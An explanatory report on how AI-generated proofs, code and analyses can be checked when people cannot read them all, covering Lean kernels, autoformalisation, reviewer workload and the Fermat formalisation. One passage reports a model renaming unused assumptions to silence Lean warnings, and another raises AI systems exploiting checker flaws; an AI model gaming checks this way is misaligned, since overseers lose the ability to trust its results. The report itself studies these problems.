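# Checking AI-generated research when people cannot read it all: formal proof, neurosymbolic checks and their limits

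## What it means to check a piece of research

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write mathematical proofs, computer programs and data analyses faster than people can read them. People have long trusted research because other people read it. Referees review a paper before it is published, and colleagues who want to build on it read it again, often more carefully. If nobody reads most of the output, it has to be checked in other ways. Software can check a proof line by line, other AI systems can act as referees, and people can check a few selected points. These methods check different things, so comparing them requires a few defined terms.

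### Proofs, programs and analyses of data

A proof goes from assumptions to a conclusion in steps, each of which must follow from what came before. *KAPPA* (2026), which describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, sorts mistakes into three kinds by how serious they are. In the first, the conclusion is false and a counterexample exists. In the second, a step needs an assumption that the authors didn't state and that doesn't follow from the ones they did. In the third, the authors' reason for a step fails, but the conclusion may well be true. So a referee who finds a bad step can't conclude from that alone that the theorem is false.

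Errors that make a program crash or print nonsense are easier to notice than errors that let it run smoothly but do something its users didn't want. To catch the less obvious errors, programmers use tests that compare the program's output with known answers, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) recall in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that when researchers made the tests in a standard benchmark for AI-written code more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed.

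Research code must also do what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases, from 72 papers, in which it did not. In one, the paper describes a neural network that multiplies a layer's output by one learned quantity and adds another, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range between 0 and 1. The code followed a different logic from the paper's in 55% of the real cases. In the rest, either the paper omits an important component of the code or the code lacks a step that the paper describes. The count excludes ordinary bugs, so the code in these cases may work correctly even though it doesn't match the paper.

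An analysis of data uses observations to support a conclusion about the world. It can go wrong in the arithmetic, in the choice of data or method, or in the final inference, when the numbers are right but do not support the conclusion. A well-known case from economics involves all three problems.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

Every check by software involves three objects, which Eigner and colleagues call the *claim*, the *artefact* and the *verdict*. The claim is what the author asserts in words, formulas, tables and figures. The artefact is what the computer runs or examines, such as a formal theorem, a script or a simulation model. The verdict is what the tool reports about the artefact, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05".

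The economic case shows how a claim can differ from the artefact behind it. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper on 20 advanced economies. For the years 1946 to 2009 they reported average growth of −0.1% a year among countries whose public debt exceeded 90% of annual output (GDP). The artefact was a spreadsheet, and a coding error in it left out the first five countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark, so the averages covered only 15. The spreadsheet program did its sums on the cells that the formula pointed to, and nothing in it connected those cells with the claim about 20 countries. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the published results from the data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online. They found the error only after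 the two economists sent them the working spreadsheet in April 2013.

The slip itself changed that average by only 0.3 percentage points, according to Reinhart and Rogoff's *Errata* (2013). Herndon and colleagues got 2.2% because they also restored years that the spreadsheet excluded and weighted the countries differently, and economists can argue over both choices. Reinhart and Rogoff got 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two growth series they used for New Zealand.

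Mismatches can arise between the claim and the artefact, and between the artefact and the verdict. A good tool prevents the second kind. If it reports an average, that is the average of the cells in the formula. The tool can't check whether the artefact matches the claim, because the claim is not one of its inputs. If the script tests a different subsample from the one in the paper, the verdict can be correct but answer a different question. Finding that a second tool agrees with the first doesn't help much, since two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. An artefact is *faithful* when it establishes exactly what the claim asserts, with the same objects, conditions and conclusion. In statistics, this includes the population, the test, the error rate and any correction for running many tests at once.

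Eigner and colleagues set out what a verdict is worth for five classes of tool:

| Tool | What its verdict establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant (Lean, Rocq) | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the author's claim |
| Computer algebra (Wolfram Language) | Identities and decisions, under stated assumptions | Whether a result checked on instances holds in general |
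| Numerical software (MATLAB) | Numbers within a stated tolerance | Cases close to the tolerance, and errors in the formulation |
| Statistical software (R) | Estimates and tests for the data and model supplied | Whether those are the data, model and test in the paper |
| Physical simulation (COMSOL) | A solution of the approximated model | Whether the model and its parameters are those in the paper |

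### The vocabulary of formal checking

A *proof assistant* is software in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. The most prominent is Lean, which dates from 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026); others include Rocq and Isabelle. Most of a proof assistant helps the writer, through an editor, a library of earlier results and procedures that search for proofs. The *kernel*, a small program that implements the rules of the logic and little else, accepts or rejects each proof. According to *What is the kernel?*, a guide to this part of Lean, developers keep the kernel small because users have to trust it. Users can ignore bugs in the search for a proof, however complicated the search is, because it must end in a complete proof written in a minimal language, which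 the kernel checks afresh. The kernel therefore needs to be *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use. Lean has three standard axioms, and a command lists the axioms a proof relies on and reveals any use of "sorry", a placeholder for a gap in a proof. When Eigner and colleagues had an AI agent prove in Lean that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, the proof used induction and only the standard axioms. This establishes that the proof is valid. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats the meaning of the theorem statement as a separate question, which the kernel does not check.

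For programs, the counterpart of a theorem statement is a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. *Formal verification* means proving by machine-checked logic that a program meets its specification, or that a mathematical statement follows from axioms. For example, the software library zlib compresses data, and decompressing the result should return the original, which gives the specification decompress(compress(data)) = data. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a proof of this property for a version of zlib that an AI system had converted into Lean, the proof assistant he created. The theorem holds for inputs smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes), and AI Engineer (2026) points out that the plain-language requirement has no such condition. Slides from Lean (2026), dated a month later, replace the fixed limit with one that the user sets. The equation also doesn't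 require the program to make the data smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it.

AI systems increasingly write the formal statement. *Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical or scientific text into a formal language. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) gives an example in which a mathematician writes "let xₙ = aⁿ⁺¹, with 0 < a < 1", and the formal version has to break the phrase into separate steps, one of which shows that such a number a exists. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) extends the term to logical reasoning problems that a theorem prover can handle once they are in symbols. A proof checker can examine the translation, but *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) observes that there is no automatic way to compare it with the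 original, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation in every case. *KAPPA* therefore treats a mistranslation as an encoding error and does not count it as a fault in the paper being checked.

*Neurosymbolic* systems combine a learned model with a logical one. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Neural networks can learn from noisy and partial data, but often lack explicit reasoning that a person could inspect. Symbolic methods reason soundly from fixed rules, but they fail when information is missing and can become too slow to use in complicated settings. The term covers many different combinations, and De Smet (2025) complains in *Defining neurosymbolic AI* that the field has no generally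 accepted formal definition. For checking research, the useful sense is a system in which a learned model proposes and a logical or algebraic component derives or checks. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, as one example.

Adding logic does not by itself remove the gap between claim and artefact. Marra and colleagues imagine a network that learns to read handwritten digits from a single rule: the digits in the first two images must add up to the digit in the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0.

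### Deduction and observation

A proof can settle for good whether 6 divides n³ − n, because the answer depends only on arithmetic. An *empirical claim* rests on observation or experiment, not on deduction alone. Proving every formula in the debt spreadsheet correct would establish that the average was right for those countries, years and weighting, but not whether high debt slows growth. The average does not show whether high debt or slow growth came first. As Herndon and colleagues note, slow growth may also increase debt, because a recession cuts tax revenue and raises public spending.

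Researchers test empirical work in two ways. *Reproduction* reruns the same analysis on the same data and can reveal errors such as a slip in a spreadsheet. *Replication* tests the same claim on new data and can show that a correctly calculated result was due to chance in the original sample. Software can reproduce an analysis with little effort, but replication may require a laboratory, patients or ten more years of economic data. Many papers combine a theorem about a statistical method, a program that implements the method, and a finding that the program extracts from data. Proving the theorem does not support the finding if the data are bad.

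### The cost of finding and the cost of checking

Checking a piece of research often takes far less work than producing it. In September 2026 the programmer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that cryptographers had set as a challenge. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is the work of one graphics processor for a year. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, and anyone can multiply them and compare the product with the original number.

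This kind of check also works regardless of where the answer came from. Earlier that month Eric Lu, an engineer at an AI company, posted a 130-digit factor of another challenge number, RSA-260. He said almost nothing about how he had found it, apart from a dubious remark about pencil and paper. Hall explains in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that one division is still enough to confirm the factor. Eigner and colleagues build on this arrangement, in which a small trusted checker tests what an untrusted finder produces. A mistake by the finder can make the check fail but cannot make a false statement pass.

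Formal proof lets a person check a long argument without reading all of it. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement but a proof hundreds of pages long. Once the proof is written in Lean, Lean's kernel checks it, and a person only has to verify that the formal statement expresses the theorem. That still takes skill, and Miranda considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof.

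Checking work is often no easier than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples where the two take similar effort: checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one's own. In some empirical work, checking an idea takes much longer than proposing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. An AI system that produces hypotheses in bulk makes this imbalance worse.

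### Five views and four questions

There are roughly five views on what should replace a full human reading. Some people would rely on machine-checked proof, where a person checks the statement and a kernel checks the argument. Others would use logic beyond mathematics, with learned models proposing scientific results and symbolic components deriving or checking them. A third group would have language models look for errors in papers, proofs, programs and analyses, arguing that the models can read what people have no time for. A fourth would have people decide only at chosen points, and Eigner and colleagues specify four of these. A fifth insists that people must still understand a result, however certain a machine has made it.

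These views differ on four questions. Did the tool check the statement that the author intended? Can an AI system exploit a flaw in the checker to pass without doing the task? How much of an empirical claim can any check cover? And can people check AI-generated research about AI before they, or the next AI systems, rely on it?

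## Why people cannot review every output

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number at 722 the next day. Referees would need years to read them all carefully. Journals, conferences and software projects face a similar imbalance between output and reviewers' time, though the evidence from software is less clear than either side of the debate suggests.

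### Mathematics

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing power as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This figure measures computation rather than elapsed time, and a company with enough chips can work on many problems at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups.

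If we assume that a referee needs 40 hours for each paper, reviewing the 722 papers would take 28,880 hours, or about 14 working years of 2,000 hours each. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives only "several hours" for a careful expert review. At five hours a paper, the total falls to 3,610 hours, or a little under two working years, but a referee who has to reconstruct a long proof can easily need more than five hours.

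Either total is possible. Even at 40 hours a paper, 722 mathematicians could finish reviewing in a week. But each would have to know the relevant area of mathematics and work unpaid, and OpenAI could have another batch ready by the time they finished.

Some of the papers need less reading because they came with code in Lean, a proof assistant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives their share as around 45% in one place and their number as 290, or 40%, in another. That leaves between 400 and 430 papers with no Lean code, including three that OpenAI later retracted because of a sign error. About 38 of the formalisations leave out the paper's main theorem.

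In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before any mathematician could check the solutions. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI were also cautious, calling the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin.

### Papers

Most scientific papers still have human authors, but AI helps many of those authors write more. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites an estimate that researchers who adopt language models produce 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and circumstances. He also cites publishers' figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the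 number of published papers grew by about 4% to 6% a year.

The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) shows how many reviewers this growth requires. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for other stages, with more than 30,000 initial submissions and 22,977 papers that went on to full review in the main track. To handle the submissions, the organisers nearly tripled the programme committee to more than 28,000 people, almost one for every submission.

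The chairs of AAAI-26, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), report in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* that every submitted paper received at least two human reviews, and that main-track papers also got one from an AI system. The workload was not extreme. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026*, describe a first round in which 22,495 papers went to 24,854 reviewers, with four people assigned to each paper, an average of between three and four papers per person. However, Biswas and colleagues warn that growth on this scale forces organisers to recruit less experienced reviewers and give them less time.

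### Code

Developers usually propose a change to shared software as a *pull request*, which other developers can read and comment on before somebody merges it. AI systems now write many of these changes. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses a trained classifier to identify AI-written Python functions in 80 million contributions by 200,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) reports the resulting estimate that AI wrote 29% to 30% of the Python functions from contributors in the United States at the end of 2024. That figure predates most of the agents that now write whole pull requests on their own.

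Developers tend to accept or reject AI coding agents' changes quickly. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that people decided on changes by OpenAI's Codex about ten times faster than on changes by humans, and suggests that the speed may reflect superficial review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' changes were merged faster at every stage of a project's life, though the overall difference was negligible. Speed alone doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code, because developers may give agents easier tasks and the recorded time includes the time a change waits for someone to open it.

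*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding share for human changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The study also found that more than half of agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward the rate for human changes, which is steady at about 14%.

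Findings on how much work a review takes also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' changes, while *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects, reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code. Published studies also differ on whether agents' changes are larger than people's. These findings don't show that each AI-written change is much harder to review. There is better evidence for concern about the number of changes and who has to read them.

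Much of the reviewing falls to a project's most experienced members. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examines open-source projects before and after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. After the launch, core developers made fewer code contributions of their own and reviewed more of other people's, relative to other contributors. The paper reports a 42.9% drop in contributions, but this figure seems to result from a lost minus sign, as the reported coefficient implies a drop of about 30%. In the same regression, reviewing rose by about 6%, a result that is only weakly significant.

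### How many errors reviewers miss

People can read a paper and still miss errors in it. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers find. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts an experiment in which investigators put nine major and five minor errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers of the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. Nearly a quarter found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. *The Peer Review Process* describes a similar test from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and no reviewer found more than five. Both experiments used medical papers, so the rates may differ for proofs or programs.

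A simple formula combines the number of outputs people read with the share of errors they catch. Suppose that AI systems produce *N* outputs and that a fraction *e* of them contain an error. People review *c* outputs, chosen at random, and catch a fraction *d* of the errors in those. There are *eN* errors in total, of which the reviewers catch *edc*. The number that pass is therefore

*eN* − *edc* = *e*(*N* − *dc*).

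Suppose 5% of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and people review 100 outputs and catch 60% of the errors in those. Then 0.05 × (1,000 − 0.6 × 100) = 47 of the 50 errors pass. The table shows how this number changes if people review more outputs or catch a smaller share of the errors.

| Outputs reviewed, of 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors that pass, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 48.5 |
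| 200 | 0.6 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 35 |

The *BMJ*'s reviewers achieved a catch rate close to 0.3. At that rate, people who read every output would still miss 35 of the 50 errors. Even at 0.6, they would have to read about 33 outputs for each error they caught. The formula assumes that reviewers choose outputs at random, so they can do better if they know which outputs are likely to be wrong.

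It also assumes that the catch rate stays the same, but there is some evidence that the rate falls when the machine is usually right. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents during 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog. The agents' code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

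Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were becoming less careful, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. They treat the fall in comments as evidence against improved code, which is not convincing because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However, experienced developers may also get better code because they have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

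In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, a follow-up on the same data, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs that the comments were getting emptier. They found no steady decline in vocabulary, technical detail or how often reviewers made specific requests. The change therefore seems more limited, since reviewers wrote fewer comments but were about as specific in them as before. Measuring the catch rate directly would require planting bugs in agents' code and seeing whether experienced reviewers find fewer of them over time.

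Reviewers can miss invented references, even though anyone can check a reference in a minute or two. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented.

### The Kepler conjecture

Long before AI systems wrote proofs, mathematicians had one that referees could not finish checking. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It combined about 250 pages of text with a large amount of computer code and data, because the argument depended on calculations that nobody could do by hand.

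The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees, who worked on it for about four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. An editor explained to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They had found no fatal mistake, and the journal still published the proof in 2005.

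In 2003 Hales had started a project to formalise the whole proof with proof assistants, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the effort at about 20 work-years and the result at about 500,000 lines of proof scripts. This settled the question that the panel had left open, but formalising proofs by hand takes too long to check papers in large numbers. At 20 work-years each, the 722 papers in OpenAI's release would take more than 14,000 work-years. Most of them are surely easier than the Kepler conjecture, but even a hundredth of that effort would be 144 work-years.

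### Would more reviewers or smaller outputs help?

AAAI-26 is good evidence that organisers can find more reviewers when they have to, but journals have found it harder. Achim cites data from a major submission system showing that editors more than doubled their invitations to reviewers between 2018 and 2024, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. At those rates, exactly doubling the invitations would have increased the number accepted by only about 2%.

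Achim's own contribution is a theoretical model of why reviewers might become even scarcer. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but an editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Good researchers can stand out by taking on ambitious projects, as long as weaker researchers find these too hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier, so the editor has more trouble telling strong work from weak, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. Reviewers volunteer because they expect to contribute to science, so they offer less time as that becomes less likely. Past a certain point, the amount of knowledge that review establishes stops growing and may fall, even if the editor follows the best possible policy. None of this happens if the editor can see quality directly. If the model is right, journals would gain more from better screening than from recruiting more reviewers,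 but Achim has not measured where the turning point lies.

Having several people read each output would catch more errors, because different reviewers notice different things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals, reports that a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that another had raised. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors independently of the others, *k* reviewers together catch 1 − 0.7^*k* of them, so it takes seven to catch more than 90%. Seven referees for each paper in OpenAI's release, at 40 hours each, would need about 100 working years in total. Even that estimate is optimistic, because some errors are hard for everyone to see, and twelve referees were not enough to check the proof of the Kepler conjecture.

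AI assistance might let each person check more, but not automatically. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 103 teams tried to reproduce published research. Teams with an AI assistant succeeded about as often as teams without one (91% against 94%) but found fewer coding errors. Today's models are more capable than those in the experiment, so assisted teams might now do better.

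The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks recruiting people to check AI output is hopeless in principle, and his rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". No producer is literally infinite, but a company can double an AI system's output by buying more computing power, while training another expert takes years.

Smaller outputs are easier to review, up to a point. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, summarises earlier studies in which developers were less likely to merge larger changes by agents, and in which a smaller share of reviewers' comments were useful when a change touched more files. But dividing a large change into small ones doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and each part still has to fit with the code around it. In Farrag's own study, 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named a piece of existing code outside the change.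 In one case, the agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's method misses many such references. These references were also more common in larger projects, where no reviewer is likely to know all the code.

Another option is to accept fewer outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* recommends limiting the material that enters review to what people can handle, because review otherwise becomes a formality. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues instead that sound work should not be held back just because its producers can't review it all. By the formula, if people accept only 100 of the 1,000 outputs and read all 100 at a catch rate of 0.6, an average of two errors get through instead of 47. But 900 outputs then go unused, and about 855 of them were correct.

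## The view that proof should replace reading: mathematics

People may not need to read most AI-generated mathematics, even if there is too much of it to read. A mathematician could read only a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, and use the kernel of a proof assistant to check the proof. Much of the case for this view comes from Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, and Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford University.

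### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Hales values the reliability of mathematics, which science depends on. A kernel checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic, which no referee does. The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows why this might matter. The theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a gap. Wiles needed about a year to close it. A kernel would not have accepted the first version, because the steps needed at the gap were missing.

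Miranda is more concerned that readers skim and trust text when a machine produces it faster than they can follow. In mathematics they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which don't grow with the length of the proof. This works even for proofs they could never follow. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026, Miranda didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on it, and saw this as a reason to want more proofs in Lean.

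De Moura told the Simons Foundation that what mathematicians love most about Lean is being able to work with people they have never met. A kernel applies the same rules to a stranger's proof as to a colleague's, so a project can accept a proof without first judging the person who sent it. The same is true of proofs from an AI system.

The reader has little work to do only if somebody has already defined the objects in the statement. For Lean, most of these definitions are in Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers have built since 2017. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by more than 700 contributors. If a statement needs objects that Mathlib lacks, it can depend on thousands of lines of new definitions, which somebody also has to read.

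### How a kernel checks a proof

Programming languages sort objects into *types*. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and giving text to a program that takes a number produces a type error. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and its proofs as objects of that type. Proving a theorem therefore means constructing such an object, which logicians call a *term*. If the logic is consistent, a false statement is a type with no objects.

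The form of a statement determines what kind of object its proof is. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "every number has property P" is a function that takes any number and returns a proof that the number has P. A proof of "some number has property P" is a pair containing a number and a proof that the number has P.

The following Lean theorem states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

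```
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, *m* and *n*. The second gives the assumptions that *m* is twice some number (`hm`) and that *n* is too (`hn`). The third states the conclusion, that *m* + *n* is twice some number *c*. A person who wants to know what the theorem says needs to read only these three lines.

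The proof starts on the fourth line, which unpacks the assumption `hm` into a number *a* and a proof, `ha`, that *m* = 2*a*. The fifth line does the same for *n*. The last line uses *a* + *b* as the number *c* and proves that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). It does this by replacing *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then multiplying out the right-hand side with `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem in Lean's library.

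`obtain`, `exact` and `rw` call *tactics*, small programs that build the term so that the author doesn't have to write it in full. The kernel receives only the finished term and works out its type from the inside outwards. Here `ha` proves *m* = 2*a* and `hb` proves *n* = 2*b*. Whenever the term applies a theorem, the kernel checks that each input has the type the theorem requires. It finds that the inner part proves *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*), and that pairing this with *a* + *b* proves that a suitable *c* exists. The kernel accepts the proof because the type of the whole term matches the theorem's statement. Two types can match even if they are written differently, for example if one contains 2 + 2 where the other contains 4, so the kernel unfolds definitions and calculates where necessary.

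If the author had given *a* × *b* instead of *a* + *b*, Lean would have stopped with an error and displayed the unproved equation, 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* × *b*), which is false for most numbers.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without a proof term. One of the three standard axioms makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another puts equivalent objects in the same class when objects are sorted into classes. The third picks an object from any type known to have one. Authors can declare further axioms, including false ones, so the list of axioms behind a proof matters. The list also shows any use of "sorry", which works as an axiom that proves anything. Lean compiles a file containing "sorry" with only a warning, so that authors can set out a long argument first and fill its gaps later.

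Most mathematicians learn to base their subject on sets, and some may wonder whether a proof in type theory counts. Hales refers them to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's. It also translates a version of that type theory into set theory extended with assumptions about very large infinite sets.

### How AI systems write formal proofs

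A wrong guess by an AI system wastes only computing time, because the kernel will reject it. Most systems therefore propose some Lean code, compile it, read the errors, revise the code and repeat. Compiling a file means running Lean on it, which turns the text into terms and passes them to the kernel. *M2F* (2026) describes such a loop for whole mathematical documents. The system saves a copy of the file, inserts a formal statement and compiles. While errors remain, it finds their source and tries a repair. If it runs out of attempts, it restores the saved copy. Any model can propose the repairs, but the system uses only Lean's output to decide whether to accept the result.

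The error messages help because they are specific. The system in *FormalScience* (2026) gets up to 25 rounds and sorts errors into six kinds, such as unknown names, mismatched types and unproved goals. For some kinds, it passes on the compiler's message and tells the model to rewrite the whole file. *AIProver* (2026) gives its prover sessions of up to 100 turns, in which it can also search Mathlib for existing theorems.

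Models can handle errors and warnings badly in this loop. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of the theory of machine learning, found that an agent facing many errors tended to abandon its proof. Telling it to fix the errors one by one brought the largest improvement the team saw. Lean also warns about an assumption that a proof never uses, which is often a sign that the theorem doesn't need it. Claude Opus 4.5, the model used in the project, tended to rename the assumption so that the warning went away, leaving the theorem with a condition it didn't need. Lean's kernel accepts the theorem with or without the condition, because both versions are true.

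The loop can handle current research. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received the source of papers on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with seven formal target theorems. They proved all seven with no "sorry" and no added axioms.

### From competition problems to Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. People had to translate the problems into Lean for it.

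Since then AI systems have taken over more of the translation. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. Hales calls this only "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to guide the AI system whenever it got stuck. Auguste Poiroux explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that people also wrote the plan that divided the proof into lemmas. But a language model wrote some of the informal proofs in that plan.

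Hales dates the next steps to the first half of 2026. In January Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering much of a standard textbook, after two weeks' work. In March Math Inc. finished formalising the solution to the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, which is related to the Kepler conjecture. The new proof was about 500,000 lines long, as long as the formal Kepler proof, which had taken 20 work-years. Pruning later cut the new proof to about 200,000 lines. In May a group at Meta formalised a large part of 26 textbooks.

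Mitchell Taylor writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) that about ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check whether his papers were formalised correctly, though he describes himself as probably the worst student in the course. More than a dozen people in his research community have now verified papers in Lean. This supports Miranda's claim that reading a formal statement takes little effort, at least for mathematicians who already know exactly what their theorem should say.

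The largest step before November was the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run in which Claude agents started on 7 August 2026 and proved the theorem on 17 August. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal in Lean, though they also commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents wrote about 13 million lines and proved 29,511 theorems on the way to the final one. They adapted 106 files from two earlier projects by mathematicians and followed a published exposition of Wiles's proof.

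Earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform described by DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which of those were ready to prove. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so an agent could use a theorem before another agent had finished proving it. Other agents usually checked whether a new statement was true before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Agents could otherwise have spent days trying to prove a false intermediate statement, although it could not have produced a false theorem.

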